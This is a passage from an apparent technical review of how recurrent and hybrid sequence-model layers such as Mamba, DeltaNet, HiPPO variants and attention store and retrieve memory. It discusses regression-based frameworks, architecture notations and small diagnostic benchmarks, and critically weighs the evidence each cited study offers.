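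This raised the small Mamba's score on finding a sentence in a long text from 84% to 92%, and on question answering from 66.7% to 76%. But in the control experiment on IFEval, a test of following instructions, adjusting the chosen layer, layer 20, left the score unchanged at 72.5%, while adjusting other layers lowered it to between 59% and 69%. Elsewhere the paper reports that IFEval had the largest gain, 17.5%, and that the average gain over the same six benchmarks was 23.32%. Both can be true only if the two figures use different units.

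Disturbing the selected entries also raised perplexity on factual prompts, by between 46% and 475% across the nine kinds of fact tested. Since the selection covers most of the vector, this doesn't reveal much about where facts are stored. For further support, Mohan and colleagues trained a modified architecture, Stable-Mamba, which reached 82% on question answering. It combines seven changes that they did not test separately, so its success could have little to do with the bottleneck.

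### Layer output, whole state or single write

| Work | What it examines | How it tests whether the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-Scope* | residual stream after each layer | steering, shown on attention-only models |
| Mohan and colleagues | weighted sum of a layer's hidden vectors | multiplying its entries |
| Hossain and colleagues | whole state and convolution inputs | no test |
| Yarden and colleagues | whole state, and the gates that control it | exchanging gates at ten tokens |
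| Sun and colleagues | singular values of the whole state | removing heads |
| Zeng and colleagues | whole states of three layers | moving them to another prompt |
| Young | whole state in training, single write in testing | replacing one write with an atom |

A layer's whole state includes facts that are missing from its output because no query has retrieved them yet, but the state mixes contributions from many tokens. A single write comes from a known token, but a later write may erase it before any query reads it.

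Young's atoms come from whole states but are used in place of single writes, which may be why they fail in DeltaNet and the larger Qwen model. Training on the writes would remove this mismatch. But because the delta rule makes each update depend on the existing state, the same word can produce a large write in one text and almost none in another. A dictionary of full updates would describe what each token added that was new to the memory, but a researcher would still need the earlier state to know what the token had replaced.

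## Can a layer's assumptions be stated before it is trained?

Before training, a designer can state exactly how a layer stores and reads its memory, because the update rule is part of the code. But training determines which keys and values each token produces, so a designer can predict little about what the memory will contain from the rule alone. Several groups have tried to design layers whose behavior is easier to explain, for example by deriving the update from a known statistical problem or by giving every number in the state a fixed meaning.

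### Memory as regression

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, treat a layer's memory as a function $m$ that should return the value $v_i$ when it receives the key $k_i$. Filling the memory is then a regression problem, which the layer solves afresh for every text:

$$m_t \approx \arg\min_m \; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \gamma_i \lVert v_i - m(k_i) \rVert^2$$

The layer's output is $m_t(q_t)$, the function $m_t$ applied to the current query $q_t$. A designer chooses the weights $\gamma_i$ on earlier tokens, the kind of function $m$ can be, and the method for finding it.

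The delta rule follows from a few simple choices. Let $m$ be linear, so that $m(k) = S^\top k$, and let the layer look only at the newest pair. Its loss is half the squared error between the value and the state's prediction:

$$L_t(S) = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert v_t - S^\top k_t \rVert^2$$

Write $e_t = v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t$ for the error before the update. Raising the entry of $S$ in row $i$ and column $j$ by a small amount raises the $j$-th entry of the prediction by that amount times the $i$-th entry of the key. The gradient is therefore $-k_t e_t^\top$, and one step against it with step size $b_t$ gives

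$$S_t = S_{t-1} + b_t k_t \left( v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t \right)^\top = (I - b_t k_t k_t^\top) S_{t-1} + b_t k_t v_t^\top$$

This is DeltaNet's update. A penalty on the size of $S$ adds decay, and Wang and colleagues show that the result is Gated DeltaNet with rescaled values and step sizes.

Linear attention takes one gradient step on the errors of all tokens so far, starting from an empty state. This state predicts zero for every key, so each error is just $v_i$, and a step of size 1 gives $\sum_i k_i v_i^\top$. The layer therefore writes each value as if the state were still empty. If the weights $\gamma_i$ shrink by a factor at each token, the same step gives Mamba-2.

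In the earlier example, a layer stored 10 under the key (1, 0) and 5 under (0.6, 0.8). Linear attention, which writes additively, returned 13 and 11, and the delta rule returned 9.4 and 5. The exact solution to the regression is the state (10, −1.25), which returns 10 and 5. All three states consist of two numbers, so the errors come from solving the regression approximately, not from too little memory. The exact solution corrects for the overlap between keys, whereas linear attention ignores it and is exact only if the keys have length 1 and are at right angles.

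Softmax attention fits a separate constant $c$ for each query instead of one function for all queries. It minimises $\sum_i s_i \lVert v_i - c \rVert^2$, where $s_i = \exp(q^\top k_i / \sqrt{d})$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $c = \sum_i s_i v_i / \sum_i s_i$, which is the attention formula. Statisticians call this a local average because the values whose keys are nearest the query count most. This is exact only if all keys have the same length, since a long key can otherwise outweigh a nearer one. The layer has to keep every key-value pair because the weights depend on the query.

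| Layer | Function it fits | Weights on earlier tokens | How it solves the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | linear | equal | one step from an empty state |
| Mamba-2 | linear | fading | one step from an empty state |
| DeltaNet | linear | equal, but later steps can undo earlier ones | one step per token |
| Gated DeltaNet | linear, with a size penalty | the same, plus decay | one step per token |
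| Softmax attention | a constant near each query | by match with the query | exactly |

The scheme correctly predicts one failure of a trained layer. Wang and colleagues trained single layers on associative recall, with keys of 64 numbers and a convolution two tokens wide. Linear attention recalled 64 pairs perfectly but not 128, because at most 64 such keys can be at right angles to one another. A layer that solved the regression exactly also handled 128 pairs, whatever the length of the text.

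However, the scheme takes the keys and values as given. In this experiment, the convolution could make each token's key from the previous token, so the layer stored which token followed which. With different keys, the same rule would store different associations. In a deeper model, each layer also computes its keys from a residual stream that the layers below have changed, so knowing every layer's rule isn't enough to tell what any of them looks up. The scheme doesn't cover purely convolutional layers.

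### One update, two objectives

*It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar framework, MIRAS, which describes a layer by four choices: the structure of its memory, the objective the memory minimises, how it retains old content, and the algorithm that updates it.

The two frameworks give linear attention different objectives. In MIRAS, the objective is to maximise the match $v_t^\top S^\top k_t$ between the value and the prediction. The gradient of this match is $k_t v_t^\top$ whatever the state contains, so each step adds $k_t v_t^\top$, the same update that Wang and colleagues derive from the squared error. Both derivations are correct, so an objective is an interpretation of the update, and the same update can have more than one. Behrouz and colleagues also note that their four choices do not fully identify a model, because the choices do not specify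 its convolutions or whether its gates depend on the input.

The framework is more useful for designing new layers. Yaad, one of three that Behrouz and colleagues propose, uses the squared error when the error is small but caps the error's influence beyond a threshold. With a threshold of 1, an error of 10 changes the memory no more than an error of 1, whereas under the delta rule it would change the memory ten times as much. A researcher knows before training that outliers will have limited influence, although the model sets the threshold from the context. Yaad's objective is clearer than in most layers, but its memory is a two-layer neural network, which is harder to read than a sum of keys and values.

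### Do trained layers follow the stated rule?

In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026), Liu, Elflein and colleagues tested whether layers designed to memorise keys and values do. They studied two designs, LaCT and ViTTT, that update a small network by gradient descent as they process input. In one test, they retrained the models with gradient ascent for these updates, which makes the fit between keys and values worse. In another, they replaced each token's query with its key.

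| Version | Language model, perplexity (lower is better) | Image classifier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| original | 16.43 | 79.34% |
| gradient ascent | 16.19 | 79.61% |
| keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 79.18% |

Taking extra descent steps when running a trained model improved the fit but worsened its predictions. Liu and colleagues conclude that these layers do not memorise and retrieve in the way their designers describe. They show that such a layer can be rewritten as linear attention with learned features if its inner network ends in a linear map without a bias term. Reducing the language model's layers to plain linear attention raised perplexity only to 16.80.

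The results are weaker evidence against memory than this conclusion suggests. Both designs maximise a match between prediction and value, as linear attention does in MIRAS. Ascent on the match with $v$ is the same as descent on the match with $-v$, and training can absorb the change of sign, as Liu and colleagues explain. A layer that stores $-v$ and flips the sign later is therefore still storing $v$. Using keys as queries also still allows a form of retrieval, because a token can retrieve what earlier tokens stored under similar keys. The extra steps put the model in conditions absent from its training.

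The results also don't carry over to the delta rule. With the squared error, gradient ascent turns the erasing term $I - b_t k_t k_t^\top$ into $I + b_t k_t k_t^\top$, so each write amplifies what the state already holds under the key, and changing the sign of the values cannot undo that. The experiments do show that the name of an objective is a poor guide to what a trained layer does with it.

### Describing a whole stack

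Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, describe how layers fit together as well as what each one does. They write every mixer as a linear map whose weights can depend on the input, so that each output is a sum of inputs weighted by $T_{ij}$. These are the same kind of token-by-token weights as in an implicit attention matrix, but *STAR* uses their algebraic form to define types of layer:

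| Layer | Weight $T_{ij}$ of token $j$ in output $i$ |
|---|---|
| attention | $\sigma(C_i B_j)$, with $\sigma$ a nonlinear function |
| linear attention | $C_i B_j$ |
| linear recurrence | $C_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1} B_j$ |
| gated convolution | $C_i K_{i-j} B_j$ |
| no mixing between tokens | zero unless $i = j$ |

The vectors $B$ and $C$ correspond to keys and queries, $A$ is the decay, and $K$ is a filter that depends only on distance. A model is written as a string of digits, five per layer. The first digit gives the layer's type, and the other four specify what it shares with other layers. In the example 21211-31112-21221-32112, the first and third layers have the same type and share some weights. The second and fourth use the same computed features, much as attention layers can share one KV cache. An intervention on those features affects both layers, so it is useful to know about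 the sharing before an experiment.

The digits also let a program create new models by recombining and mutating strings. Thomas and colleagues used this method to search for models that predict well with a small cache. Seven of the eight resulting models they evaluated were at least as good as standard hybrids, with caches up to 37% smaller. But the search judged candidates by perplexity and cache size. *LFM2 Technical Report*, a later paper from the company behind the search, says that these measures did not reliably predict scores on practical tasks or speed and memory use on real devices. Since a description of the stack and its perplexity do not settle how well a model performs, they are unlikely to show how it works.

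Theorems about stacks of layers are more precise, but they also don't establish how trained models work. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) constructs a hybrid of one Mamba layer and two attention layers that solves a version of associative recall with an added decoding step on 99% of random inputs. The Mamba state and the attention window both need to grow roughly in proportion to the vocabulary. This construction gives only one possible explanation of how a trained model does the task. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves how large a hybrid block must be to carry out chained lookups, which can rule out the explanation that a smaller block does the whole task.

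### A state with a known meaning

Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026), in *HiPPO Zoo*, fix the meaning of the state itself. They build on HiPPO, an earlier method that summarises the past of a signal as a sum of polynomials. With three polynomials, the state holds roughly the signal's average level, its slope and its curvature over a stretch of the past. Anyone can turn these numbers back into an approximate curve without training a decoder. The state $s$ changes according to

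$$\frac{ds}{dt} = A s + b f(t)$$

where $f$ is the input and the choice of polynomials fixes $A$ and $b$. The basic version has no way to favour important inputs, as Mamba does. Goffinet and colleagues add this ability, along with four others, in forms that leave the polynomials readable.

Salience HiPPO, the selective version, multiplies the right-hand side of the memory's equation by a positive number $g(t)$ that a small network computes from the current input and the state. This is equivalent to running the memory's clock faster or slower. If $g$ is 1 for an informative token and 0.01 for filler, a hundred filler tokens take up as much of the memory's time as one informative token. A researcher can calculate from $g$ how much weight the memory gives to each moment of the past.

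The associative version stores values as curves over addresses between 0 and 1. To write, it changes a curve's coefficients as little as possible to give the right value at the chosen address. This is the delta rule with a full correction, with the polynomials' values at that address as the key. The polynomials determine in advance how much a write at one address changes the values at nearby addresses.

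Goffinet and colleagues tested both versions on copying informative tokens from among filler and on recalling the latest partner of a token.

| Model | Parameters | Selective copying | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic HiPPO | 25,000 | 27.6% | 22.8% |
| Salience HiPPO | 25,000 | 100.0% | 27.1% |
| Associative HiPPO | 25,000 | 65.7% | 100.0% |
| S4D, an older state-space model, two layers | 47,000 | 96.9% | 33.2% |
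| Transformer, two layers | 51,000 | 57.5% | 32.4% |

Each version scores perfectly on the task it was made for and on no other. The comparison makes them look better than they should on recall, where guessing gives about 33%. Further tests showed that a Transformer needs position information and enough depth for this task, consistent with Arora and colleagues' findings. The baselines do not include Mamba, whose selectivity Salience HiPPO is meant to make visible.

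These layers predict real text less accurately than Mamba. On Wikipedia articles, predicted character by character, Mamba reached a perplexity of 5.54, compared with 6.80 for basic HiPPO with a small network reading its state, 7.52 for Salience HiPPO and 20.41 for the associative version. The mechanisms that solved the artificial tasks did not improve on basic HiPPO here. Goffinet and colleagues recommend these layers where transparency matters more than accuracy, and suggest placing them inside larger, more expressive models.

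Such a hybrid would be a good test, but part of its memory would still need interpreting. The polynomials show when something entered the state and how accurately the state keeps it. In a deep model, though, the input $f$ would be a learned vector from the layers below, which would be as hard to interpret as before. Training also affects what a model uses from even a transparent memory. In another experiment, they trained two forecasters with the same memory dynamics, one to predict the near future and one to predict further ahead. The first used fine detail from the recent past, and the second used smoother patterns from further back. Only the training objective explains this difference, since the update rule was the same.

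### What a diagram shows

An equation can contain a structural fact without making it easy to see. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, gives this example:

$$\sum_i \sigma(x_k w_{kri})\, t_{krij}$$

The formula processes each feature $k$ of the input separately, but readers have to trace every index to see this. Barbiero adapts a notation from physics that draws each array of numbers as a circle with one line per index. Joining two lines means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. In the diagram, the line for $k$ runs from input to output without joining another, so readers can easily see that features never mix. Unlike an ordinary flowchart, each diagram also translates directly into a line of code.

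In the notation for the delta rule, the lines for the key join because the layer compares the new key with the state, while the line for the value passes straight through. Each entry of the value therefore has its own column of the state and its own regression, and the columns share only their keys and gates. A researcher can study one column without tracking the others, as long as they hold the keys and gates at their recorded values.

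Barbiero uses the notation mainly for models that are interpretable by design, including the main components of the language model Steerling-8B. The diagram shows that Steerling is a residual model and translates into 33 lines of code. But a diagram looks the same before and after training. It can rule out some paths for information, but the learned parameters determine which of the remaining paths the model uses.

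### Small tasks as statements about behaviour

Another approach is to describe a layer by what it can learn to do. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) assembled a set of six quick tests called MAD. Three involve recalling values from a list: a plain version, one with irrelevant tokens mixed in, and one with keys and values that span several tokens. The other three are selective copying, compressing a sequence into a single vector, and memorising fixed pairs during training.

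The study trained 21 small two-block designs. All models with a fixed-size state had the same total of 4,096 numbers in it, because a larger state alone improves the scores. Mamba was best at compression, and the convolutional Hyena was best at recall with multi-token keys. Designs that alternated different mixers scored 8.1% higher on average than those that did not. Each score comes from the best of several training settings, so it shows what a design can learn under good conditions rather than what it usually learns.

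Poli and colleagues then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Among five versions of Hyena, those with higher MAD scores had lower perplexity at every compute budget. But the five are successive improvements of one design, chosen because they did well on MAD. The correlation was weaker across different families of layers, which designers of hybrids most need to compare.

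*Mechanistic Capability Probes as a Cheap Screen for Sequence-Mixer Architectures* (Ghods, Kalidoss and Hazan) made that comparison with a broader set of tests, including induction, copying, parity and state tracking. A related Princeton thesis, *A Predictive Mechanistic Benchmark for Language Modeling in Transformers and State-Space Models* (2026), describes a suite of 28 tasks that takes less than an hour on one graphics processor. On four 150-million-parameter architectures held out from the design of the screen, the rank correlation between probe scores and language-modelling loss was −0.80, meaning that better scores tended to go with lower loss.

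With only four architectures, a rank correlation of −0.80 means that the probes ranked them correctly except for one swapped neighbouring pair. A random ranking would do at least this well in 4 of the 24 possible orders. The ordinary correlation, which also uses the sizes of the differences, was stronger at −0.97, but one unusual architecture can strongly affect it when there are only four. Ghods and colleagues also ran two architectures at 1 billion parameters, and the order held, which would happen half the time by chance. The probes may well be useful for discarding weak designs with little compute, but this evidence cannot establish how reliable they are.

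Even a reliable forecast of loss would not identify a mechanism, because Mamba and attention can both pass a recall test while joining keys to values in different components. Failing a test can also matter little for ordinary text, as Merrill and colleagues found when they removed negative eigenvalues. The probes led Ghods and colleagues to a new hybrid, Hydra, which runs attention, Mamba and a third mixer called STU as parallel heads in every layer. At 1 billion parameters, Hydra matched or beat an attention-only model of the same size on training loss and most benchmarks. But the probes measured whole models, so they do not predict which of Hydra's heads will handle recall when all three types train together.
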